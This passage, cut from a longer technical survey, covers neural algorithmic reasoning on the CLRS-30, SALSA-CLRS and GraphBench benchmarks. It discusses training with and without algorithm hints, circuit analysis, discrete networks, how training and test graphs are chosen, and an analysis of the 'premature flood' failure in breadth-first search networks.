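Hints distinguish algorithms that give the same answers, such as the benchmark's four sorting algorithms. On the list $[5, 2, 4, 3, 1]$, insertion sort begins by moving the 2 in front of the 5. The textbook's bubble sort works from the right-hand end, swapping neighbouring items that are out of order, so its first pass moves the 1 to the front and gives $[1, 5, 2, 4, 3]$. Veličković and colleagues also point to earlier experiments in which networks trained on input-output pairs generalised mostly to inputs like those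 in training.

Another option is to train a separate network for each subroutine and then assemble the parts. Yan and colleagues did this in 2020, and their assembled networks stayed correct on larger inputs. But such a system is hard to reuse on a problem that nobody knows how to divide into subroutines. Training with hints is a compromise in which one network learns the whole task, with the recorded steps as extra targets. Researchers can later apply its weights to a problem that has no hints.

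### One message-passing step per hint

One message-passing step is meant to be enough to predict the next hint, which is demanding for insertion sort. When the algorithm inserts 3 into the sorted items 2, 4, 5, the network has to identify the predecessor of 3, which is 2, the largest item below it. In the same step, it has to change the predecessor of 4 from 2 to 3. One step can deliver all of this information if every node receives messages from every other node, but it would take several if items could exchange messages only with their neighbours in the list.

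The compression therefore reduces the number of steps but not the total work, and it assumes hardware that handles all pairs of nodes at once. To sort 64 items, the network performs 63 insertions at 4,096 messages per step, or about 258,000 messages, while ordinary insertion sort needs at most 2,016 comparisons. Long trajectories are also slow to train on. In the 2022 experiments, training time ranged from one to thirty hours per algorithm, mainly because some algorithms have many more hints than others.

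Whether a network can predict a hint in one step also depends on the network. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023) object that people must design hints by hand for each algorithm, and that the best hints for one architecture may not suit another.

### Training with hints

A network that uses hints encodes the current ones at each step, along with its other inputs, and decodes a prediction of the next ones. Training compares each prediction with the recorded value. If $q_k^{(t)}$ is the true value of hint $k$ at step $t$ and $\hat q_k^{(t)}$ is the prediction, the total loss is

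$$L = L_{\text{output}} + \sum_{t} \sum_{k} \ell_k\big(\hat q_k^{(t)},\, q_k^{(t)}\big).$$

The function $\ell_k$ is the usual loss for the hint's type, and each step of Bellman-Ford adds three losses, one for each hint.

The hints from one step are inputs to the next, and training can supply either the network's own predictions or the true values. In the four-node Bellman-Ford example, suppose the network predicts a distance of 0.6 for $b$ after round 2, when the true value is 0.5. If training feeds this prediction back, a correct third round gives $c$ a distance of 1.0, and the loss penalizes the difference from the target of 0.9. If training supplies the true 0.5, the same round gives 0.9.

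Supplying the true values during training is called teacher forcing. It lets the network learn each step from correct inputs but does not train it to recover from its own mistakes, and at test time it has only its own predictions. Veličković and colleagues used noisy teacher forcing, in which each step receives the true hints with probability 0.5. The chance of four uncorrected steps in a row is then one in sixteen, whereas an insertion sort of 64 items at test time requires about sixty in a row.

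Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi note that Ibarz and colleagues removed teacher forcing in *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner* (2022). The network received its own predicted hints throughout training, as it would at test time.

### How many steps to run

Hints also affect the network at test time, even though it no longer receives their values. In the standard setup, the number of recorded hints determines how many times the processor runs. For Bellman-Ford, this number reveals how many edges the longest shortest path has, so the network never has to determine when to stop. Veličković and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and suggest removing it with a termination network like the one in their 2019 design.

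The step count can affect a network's score even when the network doesn't use hints. On the same sorting task, one such network scored between 68.5% and 81.3%, depending on which sorting algorithm's step count it used. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova attribute the spread to the step counts, but the standard errors were between 2 and 7 points, so some of it may be chance. Their own hint-free network scored between 89.7% and 91.1% across four choices of step count.

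### Training without hints

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova suspected that a recorded sequence of steps could hold back a network that is better at processing items in parallel. They also noticed that earlier comparisons had been unfair to hint-free training, because a network with hints decodes them after each step and encodes them again before the next, which adds a round of computation that the usual hint-free network lacked.

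They restored the extra round without supervising it, so the network could use it for any information. They also removed the position feature from tasks whose answers do not depend on it, and fixed the number of steps at $n$ for lists and $5n$ for graphs. The table gives some of their scores, in percent, on inputs of 64 nodes. All four versions used the same processor.

| Task | Hints ignored | Standard hints | Hint-ReLIC | Modified, no hints |
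|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort | 77.3 | 75.3 | 92.7 | 90.7 |
| Heapsort | 68.5 | 32.1 | 95.2 | 90.7 |
| Binary search | 93.2 | 74.6 | 89.7 | 85.3 |
| Strongly connected components | 57.6 | 38.5 | 76.8 | 66.4 |
| Bellman-Ford | 93.3 | 96.7 | 95.5 | 95.3 |
| Floyd-Warshall | 40.8 | 46.5 | 72.2 | 42.2 |
| Prim | 85.3 | 87.6 | 88.0 | 85.7 |

The modified network beat standard hint training on 14 of 18 tasks. Four of those wins are on sorting tasks, which are identical without hints and share one model, so counting them once gives a fairer total of 11 of 15. Even the network that ignored hints beat standard hint training on 12 of the 18 tasks, though many of the gaps are small compared with the variation between training runs.

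The Hint-ReLIC column is the best evidence for hints. Bevilacqua and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. It uses the trajectory to identify which parts of the input cannot affect the next step, changes those parts, and trains the network to predict the same next step. In bubble sort, for instance, the next step depends on only two items, so the others can take any values. Hint-ReLIC beat the modified hint-free network on nine of the eleven graph tasks for which both have scores, and by 30 points on Floyd-Warshall. The weak results of standard hint training therefore came at least partly from how it used the hints.

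Rodionov and Prokhorenkova improved sorting further without using any recorded steps. The lists $[5, 2, 4, 3, 1]$ and $[90, 12, 40, 31, 7]$ have their items in the same relative order, so any algorithm that sorts by comparing items makes the same moves on both. They added a loss that trained the network to give corresponding items in such lists similar vectors at every step. This raised the sorting score from 90.7% to 98.7%, above Hint-ReLIC. A similar loss based on the order of edge weights made almost no difference to Kruskal's and Prim's algorithms. The added loss for sorting gives the network information about sorting algorithms that is not explicit in input-output pairs, without imposing a trajectory.

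*FloydNet* also compares training with and without hints. Its network, which keeps a vector for every pair of nodes, scored as follows on 64-node inputs:

| Task | With hints | Without hints |
|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 100.0% | 75.1% |
| Longest common subsequence | 95.7% | 86.1% |
| Optimal binary search tree | 82.9% | 74.5% |
| Quickselect | 52.6% | 80.3% |
| Floyd-Warshall | 64.2% | 96.2% |
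| Binary search | 24.7% | 94.5% |

Hints helped on all three dynamic programming tasks and on depth-first search, whose answer depends on the order in which the algorithm visits nodes. On nine other tasks, the version with hints ran out of memory and has no score. The network's published average on CLRS-30 uses hint-trained results for some tasks and hint-free results for others.

The hint-free version also generalised better to larger graphs. On random graphs of 160 nodes, ten times the training size, it scored 99.3% on Dijkstra's algorithm, compared with 75.2% with hints. On minimum spanning trees the scores were 97.6% and 38.9%. But hint prediction uses so much memory that the networks with hints had only 8 layers, while those without had 32 to 80. This difference in depth could explain much of the gap, but it cannot explain why three other, simpler networks in the same comparison also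 did better without hints on both tasks.

### Hints as the only memory

In 2024, Bohde and colleagues took the opposite approach with ForgetNet, which discards the network's node vectors after every step. An algorithm's next step depends only on its current state, so if the hints record that state completely, the network doesn't need vectors from earlier steps. Carrying them over also lets it store information unrelated to the algorithm.

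The scores collected in *FloydNet* are mixed. A variant called G-ForgetNet averaged 82.9% on CLRS-30, compared with 80.0% for the network of Ibarz and colleagues. It scored higher on insertion sort (98.4% against 87.2%) but lower on quicksort (73.3% against 85.7%). Discarding the carried vectors is harmless only if the hints contain everything the next step needs. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi tested discarding them on breadth-first search. All 23 copies of their network passed a test on deep graphs when they carried no vectors between steps, compared with 17 of 23 when they did. Removing an unnecessary input feature worked just as well.

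Hints also contain information about one another. In depth-first search, a node is white before the search discovers it, grey while the search explores its descendants, and black when it is finished. A node with a discovery time but no finishing time must therefore be grey. Huang, Peng and colleagues, in *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction*, used such dependencies as a further training signal. They added a module that reconstructs the current hints from the encoder's vectors, then made its task harder by masking some of them. The average score on CLRS-30 rose from 83.6% to 87.1% with reconstruction and to 88.4% with masking. Their paper appeared at AAAI in 2026, well after hint-free training had become competitive.

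### What a sorting network computes

Veličković and colleagues, who designed CLRS, expected that networks trained with hints would usually deviate from the target algorithm in subtle ways. For insertion sort, the deviation is large.

A network that connects every pair of items has little need to sort one item at a time. The correct predecessor of an item $v$ with value $x_v$ is the item with the largest value below it:

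$$\max\{x_u : x_u < x_v\}.$$

In message-passing terms, each item receives the values smaller than its own and takes the largest. In $[5, 2, 4, 3, 1]$, the 4 receives 2, 3 and 1, so its predecessor is 3. In principle, one step of message passing is enough to find every pointer in the answer. The recorded trajectory for 16 items takes 15 steps to reach the same result.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained the official CLRS baseline on insertion sort for *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* and recorded its two kinds of loss separately. The output loss fell quickly, while the hint loss stayed almost constant and the accuracy of a representative hint remained low throughout the run. They then took the decoder that normally produces the final answer and applied it to the node vectors after every earlier step, using 64 lists of 16 items:

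| After step | Network's vectors decode to a sorted list | Insertion sort has finished |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 of 64 | 0 |
| 3 | 13 of 64 | 0 |
| 4 | 32 of 64 | 0 |
| 10 | 52 of 64 | 0 |
| 14 | not given here | 5 |
| 15 | not given here | 64 |

Real insertion sort cannot finish this early on a random list, because it reaches the last few items last and they almost always need moving. Mylonas and Spyropoulos call this behaviour of the network "rush-to-output" and interpret it as a shortcut. They caution that an early answer does not identify the procedure the network uses instead, and that the decoder was never trained to read vectors from the middle of a run. Their loss curves also cover only 1,000 training steps, a tenth of the standard number, so the hint predictions might have improved later.

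Earlier evidence from Rodionov and Prokhorenkova supports this. In 2023, they compared each intermediate prediction with the final answer on lists of 64 items. A network without hints had almost all of its final pointers within the first few steps. A network with hints updated its pointers more sequentially, but it had not learned how the hints relate to the output. The researchers suggested that a network may learn the hints as a separate task, and that its performance on that task may have little effect on the answer.

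### Finding the circuit

Decoding the vectors shows when an answer becomes available, but not how the network computed it. To find the computation, *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) searches for a circuit, a small set of connections between neurons that accounts for a particular behaviour. The method is borrowed from research on language models.

The method runs the network on a normal graph and on a corrupted copy. For shortest paths, the corruption sets all edge weights to zero and exchanges the starting values of the source and the other nodes. Each connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ then receives the score

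$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{v \in V} \big(z'_{i,v} - z_{i,v}\big)\, \frac{\partial L_v}{\partial \psi_j},$$

where $z_{i,v}$ and $z'_{i,v}$ are the activations of neuron $i$ at node $v$ on the normal and corrupted graphs, $\psi_j$ is the output of neuron $j$, and $L_v$ measures how much the answer at $v$ changed. The score estimates how much the answer depends on that connection, without the cost of removing connections one at a time. The method averages the scores over many graphs, takes absolute values, and builds a circuit out of complete paths from input to output that contain the highest-scoring connections.

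He and colleagues first applied this method to a network for two rounds of Bellman-Ford, trained in the same way as the sparse network of Nerem and colleagues. The method found a circuit of 10 of the network's 18,240 connections, which matches the smallest implementation that theory predicts. Keeping only these 10 connections gave a test error of 0.0545, slightly below the full network's 0.0578, while removing them raised the error to about 21,870. The circuit is therefore both sufficient and necessary, and this network does compute Bellman-Ford.

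The full network worked on large graphs after about 1,000 passes through the training data, but it still relied on a larger circuit that was harder for a person to read. The final circuit of 10 connections did not work on its own until about pass 3,000, after the penalty on non-zero weights had removed the other connections.

A second network learned shortest paths and breadth-first search together. It had to give each node's distance and also say whether the search could reach the node within two steps. It got every reachability answer right on a test set of much larger graphs, but the circuit contained no separate search. The network computed reachability as

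$$-0.2927\,c + 2.6463,$$

where $c$ is its internal value for the node's distance. A positive result means "reachable", so the network marks a node as reachable when $c$ is below about 9. This works on the test graphs because unreachable nodes keep a starting distance of 1,000. A path with large enough edge weights should defeat it, whereas real breadth-first search ignores edge weights. No score on the existing test set would have revealed the problem.

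In a harder case, one network learned seven CLRS tasks at once. Its processor had 99,712 connections, and the circuits under comparison each used less than 1% of them. The circuits for Dijkstra, Prim and Bellman-Ford overlapped strongly, as did those for depth-first search, articulation points and bridges. This makes sense because the first three algorithms all use edge weights, and the standard methods for articulation points and bridges are built on depth-first search. But the network got only 36% of depth-first search answers right on the test graphs, so a circuit that reproduces its behaviour cannot be a correct implementation of depth-first search. The overlaps are evidence that related tasks share parts of a network, but they do not show that those parts implement the textbook subroutines.

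### Networks with steps that can be checked

Researchers can restrict a network so that its steps are easy to inspect, instead of searching the finished network for an algorithm. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) does this with three changes to a network that uses attention, which aggregates messages by weighting them by relevance.

After every step, the network replaces the vector of each node and edge with one of a small, fixed set of states. Small errors cannot build up, because the next step always starts from a state that occurred in training. The network also uses "hard" attention, so each node takes exactly one message instead of a weighted mixture, in which the weight of the right message would shrink as the number of neighbours grew.

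The network handles numbers such as edge weights separately from node states, since a small set of states cannot hold them. Numbers can influence which message a node chooses, but they never enter its state. The network learns when to keep, move or increment a number, and ordinary arithmetic computes the result, so the network never has to learn addition. In the four-node example, $a$ has a distance of 0.2 and the edge from $a$ to $b$ has a weight of 0.3. The network keeps the 0.3 on the edge and pushes the 0.2 onto it, which gives 0.5, and then pushes the sum to $b$.

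They trained the network with full teacher forcing. This method usually gives a network no practice with slightly wrong inputs, but that does not matter when every correct step ends in exactly the right state. They trained on graphs of at most 16 nodes and tested on SALSA-CLRS, a version of the benchmark by Minder and colleagues (2023) with sparse graphs of up to 1,600 nodes. On all six tasks, including depth-first search, Dijkstra and Prim, the network got every node of every graph right in each of five training runs. On shortest paths with 1,600 nodes, the better of two ordinary networks got 84.5% of the nodes right but no whole graph right. Without the discrete states, the new design did no better than these ordinary networks.

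Even a perfect score covers only the graphs tested. The finite set of states allows a stronger check, because a node's next state depends only on its current state and the single message it receives. Breadth-first search needs just two node states, reached and not reached. An unreached node should change state exactly when its message comes from a reached neighbour, and a reached node should never change. Researchers can test each of these cases on the trained network, then check that the attention always gives priority to the right kind of neighbour and uses numbers only to break ties. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova ran such checks on their trained networks and concluded that the networks follow the intended algorithms on graphs of any size.

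The guarantee applies only to the trained network that was inspected, and another training run might produce a faulty one. The number of steps still comes from the reference algorithm rather than the network. The restrictions also limit what one step can do. For example, a node that takes only one message cannot average over its neighbours in a single step, so some CLRS trajectories would need different hints or a more flexible design.

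The method also depends on hints, which supply the states. When the same researchers trained a discrete network for breadth-first search without hints, it never reached a perfect score, even on validation data. The best networks used their $k$ available states to number the layers of nodes around the source, and most of their correct pointers lay within the first $k$ layers. This approach is reasonable for small graphs but fails at distances greater than those in training.

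Mylonas and Spyropoulos adapted the discrete design to insertion sort in response to the shortcut they had found. Their network places the items in a chain, so a value can move only one place per step. Each item has one of six states, such as "the item now being inserted" or "the item to its left". The network receives the results of all comparisons between neighbours and learns how to use them. After training on lists of 16 items, it sorted every test list of 64 and 128 items correctly and gave every item the right state.

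When an item reaches its place, the next item in line has to begin moving, but it may be too far away in the chain to receive that information directly. The network therefore has an additional node that collects information from all the edges and sends a summary to every item. Mylonas and Spyropoulos expected the training signals for states and values to be enough for this node to learn its function, but they had to add another signal indicating at each step whether the current insertion was finished. Without that signal, the network sorted none of the test lists correctly, even at the training length of 16.

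## Choosing the training and test inputs

The test inputs of CLRS-30 are larger than its training inputs and differ from them in several other ways that come with size, but the number of hops a search has to cover hardly changes.

### The CLRS-30 split

For each algorithm, Veličković and colleagues provide 1,000 training trajectories and 32 validation trajectories on inputs of 16 nodes, and 32 test trajectories on inputs of 64 nodes. If an algorithm gives one answer for the whole graph instead of one per node, the test set has 64 times as many trajectories, which keeps the number of scored answers similar across tasks. All numerical inputs, such as edge weights and list items, are uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. Standard training takes 10,000 steps with 32 trajectories each, so it uses every training trajectory about 320 times.

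Most of the graphs come from the Erdős-Rényi model, in which each possible edge is present independently with probability $p$. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues, 2022) gives $p$ as 0.5 in most cases. At that value all graphs on a given set of nodes are equally likely, but samples still look alike because each has close to half of the possible edges.

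These graphs also stay shallow as they grow. Two nodes are more than two hops apart only if no edge joins them and none of the other $n-2$ nodes is a neighbour of both. Any one of those nodes is a neighbour of both with probability $p^2$, so

$$P(\text{distance} > 2) = (1-p)\,(1-p^2)^{\,n-2}.$$

With $p = 0.5$, the probability that two given nodes are more than two edges apart is 0.9% for 16 nodes and about one in a hundred million for 64. A breadth-first search therefore needs a third step on at most 13% of the 16-node graphs and almost never on the 64-node graphs.

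Bellman-Ford has to search further, because the lightest path often detours over several light edges. But on dense graphs with uniform random weights, the average number of edges on the lightest path grows only about as fast as $\ln n$, and $\ln n$ rises from just 2.8 to 4.2 between 16 and 64 nodes. A high score on either algorithm is therefore evidence that a model can handle short searches, but little evidence that it can handle paths with dozens of edges.

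### What else changes with size

With a fixed $p$, a node has on average $(n-1)p$ neighbours, which is 7.5 in the training graphs and 31.5 in the test graphs, so each aggregation merges about four times as many messages at test time.

The numbers in the input also get closer together as the input grows. Sixteen random numbers between 0 and 1 are on average 1/17 apart, and 64 are on average 1/65 apart, so sorting the longer list requires finer comparisons. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) measured this effect in networks that pick the highest-priority item from a set. The networks' learned scores were off by a few thousandths of the priority range, which made no difference among 16 items but determined the answer among thousands. Shortest-path distances also shrink, by a factor of roughly three between 16 and 64 nodes, because a larger dense graph has more low-weight paths.

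The position feature also causes a problem, because its values are 1/16 apart in training and 1/64 apart in the test. Mahdavi and colleagues took a network that performed depth-first search perfectly on 16-node graphs and gave it the first 16 nodes of a 64-node graph. These nodes also formed a random graph, but their positions ran from 0 to 0.25 instead of 0 to 1, and the network failed. To address this, they replaced the evenly spaced positions in about half of the training graphs with sorted random numbers. The score on 64-node inputs rose from 25% to 32% for depth-first search, from 27% to 48% for maximum subarray and from 81% to 92% for matrix chain multiplication.

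To separate the effects of size and degree, they also built test sets from regular graphs, in which every node has exactly $K$ neighbours. One experiment doubled the number of nodes from 16 to 32 and kept $K$ at 4. Another kept 32 nodes and raised $K$ from 4 to 8, and a third changed both. The network passed messages only along the edges of the graph and trained on 100,000 graphs without hints. The table shows the percentage of correct node answers:

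| Algorithm | Larger graphs | Higher degree | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Bellman-Ford | 99.6 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Depth-first search | 81.8 | 98.9 | 74.6 |
| Topological sorting | 93.8 | 98.6 | 94.3 |
| Prim | 95.3 | 85.7 | 87.0 |
| Kruskal | 61.7 | 51.7 | 49.8 |
| Floyd-Warshall | 64.5 | 52.0 | 63.8 |
| Mean of all nine algorithms | 87.9 | 86.9 | 84.8 |

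Performance on depth-first search drops mainly when the graphs are larger, which makes sense for an algorithm that visits nodes one after another. Performance on the two spanning-tree algorithms and Floyd-Warshall drops more when the degree is higher. On average, performance is worst when both change, but the two effects do not simply add up, since results on Floyd-Warshall were better with both changes than with higher degree alone. The official test quadruples the number of nodes, so we cannot tell from these figures how much of the loss there comes from size and how much from degree.

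### More training data, and a validation set that cannot choose

A thousand graphs may be too few to determine which algorithm the network should learn. On a tree, for example, breadth-first and depth-first search give identical pointers, since every node points to its parent. Mahdavi and colleagues increased the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 samples and kept the same test set. The average score over 24 distinct tasks rose from 60.9% to 69.2%. Random positions added another 1.9 points and a new network design added 3.2, so most of the improvement came from more samples of the same kind.

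Ibarz and colleagues made similar changes in 2022, in the paper where they also dropped teacher forcing. They generated fresh training samples throughout the run, mixed sizes up to 16 nodes, varied the edge probability and the length of the search string, and randomised the positions. The test inputs stayed the same. Scores before and after these changes therefore reflect different training data as well as different networks.

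The validation set resembles the training set, so almost every network does well on it, and validation scores don't show which networks will do well on larger inputs. On the task of finding articulation points (nodes whose removal splits the graph), all the designs that Mahdavi and colleagues tried scored 100% on validation and between 69% and 88% on the test. On the task of finding bridges (edges whose removal splits the graph), one network's test score rose from about 30% to over 90% after its validation score was already almost perfect. The standard procedure of stopping training when the validation score stops improving could have missed that gain.

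Mahdavi and colleagues' best network for finding bridges scored above 98% on the official test. But most bridges in that test lie on chains of nodes that hang off the rest of the graph, and a network may find those without checking whether an edge is the only connection between two parts of the graph. The researchers therefore built 1,000 pairs of graphs. In each pair, the first graph had two dense communities joined by a single edge, and the second had an additional edge between the communities, so the original edge was no longer a bridge. Random guessing would label the original edge correctly in both graphs in 25% of pairs. The network did so in only seven of the 1,000 pairs, which means it nearly always gave the edge the same label in both graphs.

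### SALSA-CLRS: sparse graphs of up to 1,600 nodes

The standard CLRS networks connect every pair of nodes, so going from 16 to 1,600 nodes would increase the messages per step from 256 to about 2.6 million. *SALSA-CLRS* (Minder, Grötschla and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by sending messages only along the edges of sparse graphs, and tests on graphs up to 100 times the size of the training graphs.

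SALSA-CLRS can only include algorithms whose inputs, hints and outputs all fit on the nodes and edges of a sparse graph. It keeps four from CLRS-30: breadth-first search, depth-first search, Dijkstra and Prim. It adds two from distributed computing, where each node works with information from its neighbours. One computes eccentricity, the distance in hops from a node to the node farthest from it. The other finds a maximal independent set, a set of nodes with no edges between them that would gain an edge if any other node were added. This second algorithm makes random choices, so the benchmark draws the random numbers in advance and gives them to the network as input.

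The training graphs are Erdős-Rényi graphs of at most 16 nodes. The test graphs come from three families: Erdős-Rényi, Watts-Strogatz and Delaunay. In the Erdős-Rényi family, the edge probability is just high enough to keep the graph connected, so the average degree grows only with the logarithm of the size. Watts-Strogatz graphs start as a ring in which nodes link to their near neighbours, and random rewiring then creates a few shortcuts. Delaunay graphs join random points in the plane into triangles. Their edges link only nearby points, so a search has to cross the plane in small steps.

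Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi measured how deep breadth-first search goes in each family, partly on the official graphs and partly on new ones from the same generator. The next table sets the average depth in hops beside the node accuracy of a pointer graph network (PGN), a message-passing network with maximum aggregation, which Minder and colleagues trained without hints:

| Nodes | Erdős-Rényi: depth, accuracy | Watts-Strogatz: depth, accuracy | Delaunay: depth, accuracy |
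|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.6, 100.0% | 2.7, 100.0% | 3.3, 100.0% |
| 80 | 3.5, 99.8% | 6.2, 95.5% | 6.8, 98.2% |
| 160 | 3.6, 99.5% | 7.0, 88.7% | 8.9, 90.4% |
| 800 | 4.1, 99.0% | 11.9, 75.9% | 16.6, 53.6% |
| 1,600 | 4.4, 98.9% | 8.9, 80.6% | 22.3, 40.3% |

Accuracy follows search depth more closely than graph size. On Erdős-Rényi graphs, a hundredfold increase in size lowers accuracy by only about one point, because the search gets less than two hops longer. The Watts-Strogatz graphs with 1,600 nodes are shallower than those with 800, and the network does better on them. The network would have scored almost perfectly at breadth-first search on a benchmark with only Erdős-Rényi graphs.

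The other algorithms are not equally sensitive to the family. These are the PGN's scores on the training size and on the largest graphs:

| Algorithm | Erdős-Rényi, 16 | Erdős-Rényi, 1,600 | Watts-Strogatz, 1,600 | Delaunay, 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 74.2% | 25.8% | 21.3% | 35.4% |
| Dijkstra | 99.6% | 92.2% | 72.5% | 51.0% |
| Prim | 97.3% | 71.9% | 65.1% | 66.8% |
| Maximal independent set | 99.6% | 97.3% | 86.1% | 98.6% |
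| Eccentricity | 100.0% | 64.6% | 5.2% | 0.0% |

The eccentricity row counts whole graphs, while the independent-set row uses an F1 score, which penalises both missing and wrongly included nodes, so scores are comparable only within a row. Scores for independent sets fall least as the graphs get larger. The algorithm for finding them takes a number of steps that grows only logarithmically with graph size, whereas eccentricity requires information to travel across the entire graph. The PGN performed best overall of the three baselines, though the RecGNN network did better on deep breadth-first searches, scoring 55.6% on the largest Delaunay graphs.

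### GraphBench: a new size and a new kind of graph

*GraphBench* (Stoll, Qian and colleagues, 2025) changes both graph size and graph family between training and test, and varies how much the family changes. The benchmark covers many uses of graph learning, from weather forecasting to chip design, and its algorithmic part has seven tasks: topological sorting, bridges, minimum spanning tree, maximum flow, maximum clique (the largest set of nodes that are all joined to one another), Steiner tree (the tree of least total edge weight that connects a chosen set of nodes) and bipartite matching. The selection rules of CLRS-30 would have excluded maximum flow, because its answer is a number, and maximum clique and Steiner tree, because they are NP-hard.

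Every task has a million training graphs of 16 nodes, a thousand times the number of samples in CLRS-30. It also has 10,000 test graphs of 128 nodes. The validation graphs are the same size as the test graphs and come from the same families, so researchers can select the network that generalises best, which the CLRS-30 validation set does not allow. However, this selection uses information about the test distribution.

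The three difficulty levels differ in the graph families used for training and testing. At the easy level, training uses three families and the test adds three more. At the medium level, training uses only Erdős-Rényi graphs and the test uses all six families. The hard level also trains only on Erdős-Rényi graphs but removes them from the test, so no family occurs in both. The additional families include Barabási-Albert graphs, in which new nodes tend to attach to well-connected ones, forming a few hubs, and block models, which divide the nodes into groups and set the edge probability within and between them.

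Stoll and colleagues tested several designs, including GIN (a common message-passing network) and a graph transformer, which lets all nodes exchange information through attention. The table shows scores at the easy, medium and hard levels. The first five rows are F1 scores, where higher is better, and the last two are average errors, where lower is better.

| Task | GIN | Graph transformer |
|---|---|---|
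| Bridges | 98.3 / 96.2 / 96.8 | 92.7 / 87.6 / 89.0 |
| Minimum spanning tree | 69.1 / 72.9 / 61.1 | 85.7 / 85.0 / 84.2 |
| Bipartite matching | 75.3 / 64.0 / 66.0 | 74.0 / 69.2 / 67.4 |
| Steiner tree | 66.9 / 58.5 / 63.8 | 66.9 / 56.7 / 52.1 |
| Maximum clique | 45.8 / 40.0 / 41.0 | 54.1 / 48.6 / 48.7 |
| Topological sorting (error) | 0.10 / 0.15 / 0.13 | 0.12 / 0.13 / 0.15 |
| Maximum flow (error) | 3.4 / 9.6 / 9.5 | 4.3 / 6.4 / 6.5 |

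The difficulty levels made less difference than Stoll and colleagues expected, except on maximum flow. The gap between medium and hard is small because both levels train only on Erdős-Rényi graphs, and five sixths of the medium test already consists of other families. GIN's results for spanning trees also varied by up to 20 points between training runs, more than they differed between levels.

High scores on the bridges task need the same caution as in CLRS-30. With the settings listed for this task, two of the generators produce trees, in which every edge is a bridge. Fewer than one in a thousand Erdős-Rényi graphs with 128 nodes and the listed edge probability of 0.11 contain a bridge. On these graphs, a network could answer correctly by recognising the kind of graph, without examining individual edges.

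Further tests took the networks from the medium level to graphs of up to 512 nodes, and the larger graphs were not always harder. GIN's score on maximum clique fell from 35.0 to 26.7, but its score on spanning trees rose from 61.0 at 128 nodes to 88.2 at 512. Stoll and colleagues suspect a side effect of the generators, whose graphs change in average degree and connectivity as they grow.

### Fitting every hint and failing on deep graphs

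None of the test sets in SALSA-CLRS is both deep and dense. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi built deep, dense graphs for their breadth-first search experiment, in which six of 23 networks fitted every training hint but later marked nodes as reached too early. They call this failure a premature flood.

The training graphs came from the benchmark's generator, had 4 to 16 nodes, and were at most eight hops deep. Only 156 of their 61,200 nodes were still unreached after the fifth step of the search, so from then on the correct hint was nearly always "everything reached". A network that marked every node as reached at step 16 would have made no mistake in training.

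The deep test graphs were chains of up to 64 clusters. Each cluster had 16 nodes, all joined to one another, and two random edges connected it to the next. In the longest chains, the search had to go 77 hops on average. The six failing networks began to flood after 4 to 42 steps, depending on the network. Depth alone did not cause this, because all six were exact on mazes about 400 hops deep, where a node has only two neighbours on average. They were also exact on chains with clusters of 4 or 8 nodes.

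The flood was caused by an input that breadth-first search does not need. Besides the source mark, the network received each node's degree divided by eight. This number averaged 0.62 in training and exceeded 1.38 for only 1% of nodes, but it was about 1.9 everywhere in the chains of 16-node clusters. The researchers tested its effect by giving the trained networks the same value for every node, leaving the graphs unchanged. One network flooded after 48 steps at 1.6, after 16 at 1.9, after 4 at 2.5 and after 2 at 3.0. At 1.9, all six networks also flooded on the mazes, where they had been perfect. At 1.0, all 23 networks were exact on every test set.

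The error builds up in the vector that each node carries from step to step. When the researchers reset this vector to zero every four steps and kept only the record of reached nodes, five of the six networks worked again. The vector might have been counting steps and triggering the flood at a learned number. To test this, the researchers ran the networks with a typical degree value for the first few steps before switching to the true one. A counter would have advanced during those steps, but in all six networks the flood came later than a counter would predict. In three networks the typical steps brought the flood hardly any closer, and in the other three they brought it closer, but by less than a counter would. An unusual input appears to push the vector gradually towards the region that the network classifies as "reached".

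The same input also did damage on shallow graphs. On Erdős-Rényi graphs with 800 nodes, only four hops deep, many degrees lie beyond the usual training range, and average node accuracy was 58%. This gives two tests for any remedy:

| Change | Networks failing on deep chains | Node accuracy, 800-node Erdős-Rényi |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 23 | 58% |
| Set the degree input to 1.0 at test time | 0 of 23 | 100% |
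| Train without the degree input | 0 of 23 | 100% |
| Add 200 chains of dense clusters to the training set | 0 of 23 | 100% |
| Add 2,000 long, sparse grids to the training set | 1 of 23 | 44% |
| Block the training signal between steps | 0 of 23 | 77% |
| Start half of the training graphs from random vectors | 1 of 23 | 54% |
| Add training that starts midway through a run | 5 of 23 | 62% |

Normally, an error at a late step also adjusts what the network writes into its vectors at earlier steps. Blocking this backward signal makes each step learn only from its own error. This removed the floods in this experiment, but the difference between 6 and 0 failures out of 23 is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Blocking the signal did not prevent floods in two variants of the network, and even the networks it had protected flooded when the researchers raised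 the degree input further.

Adding dense graphs was more reliable, and they did not need to be deep. A set of 2,000 short dense chains, none deeper than the deepest original training graph, removed every flood. The sparse grids, though up to 26 hops deep, helped much less on the dense graphs. For this network, the lack of high-degree nodes in the original training data mattered more than the lack of long searches. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi had thought short dense chains would probably leave the flood rate unchanged, and they report that this prediction failed.

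Removing the degree input does not always prevent failure, because degree can still enter through the aggregation. Of 23 networks that had no degree input but summed over neighbours instead of averaging, 15 failed on the deep chains. A node there adds up 15 to 18 vectors, compared with a median of 5 in training. Scaling one of the sums back to the training median repaired 15 of the 25 networks that failed in this and a parallel experiment, so the size of the sums explains many of the failures but not all.

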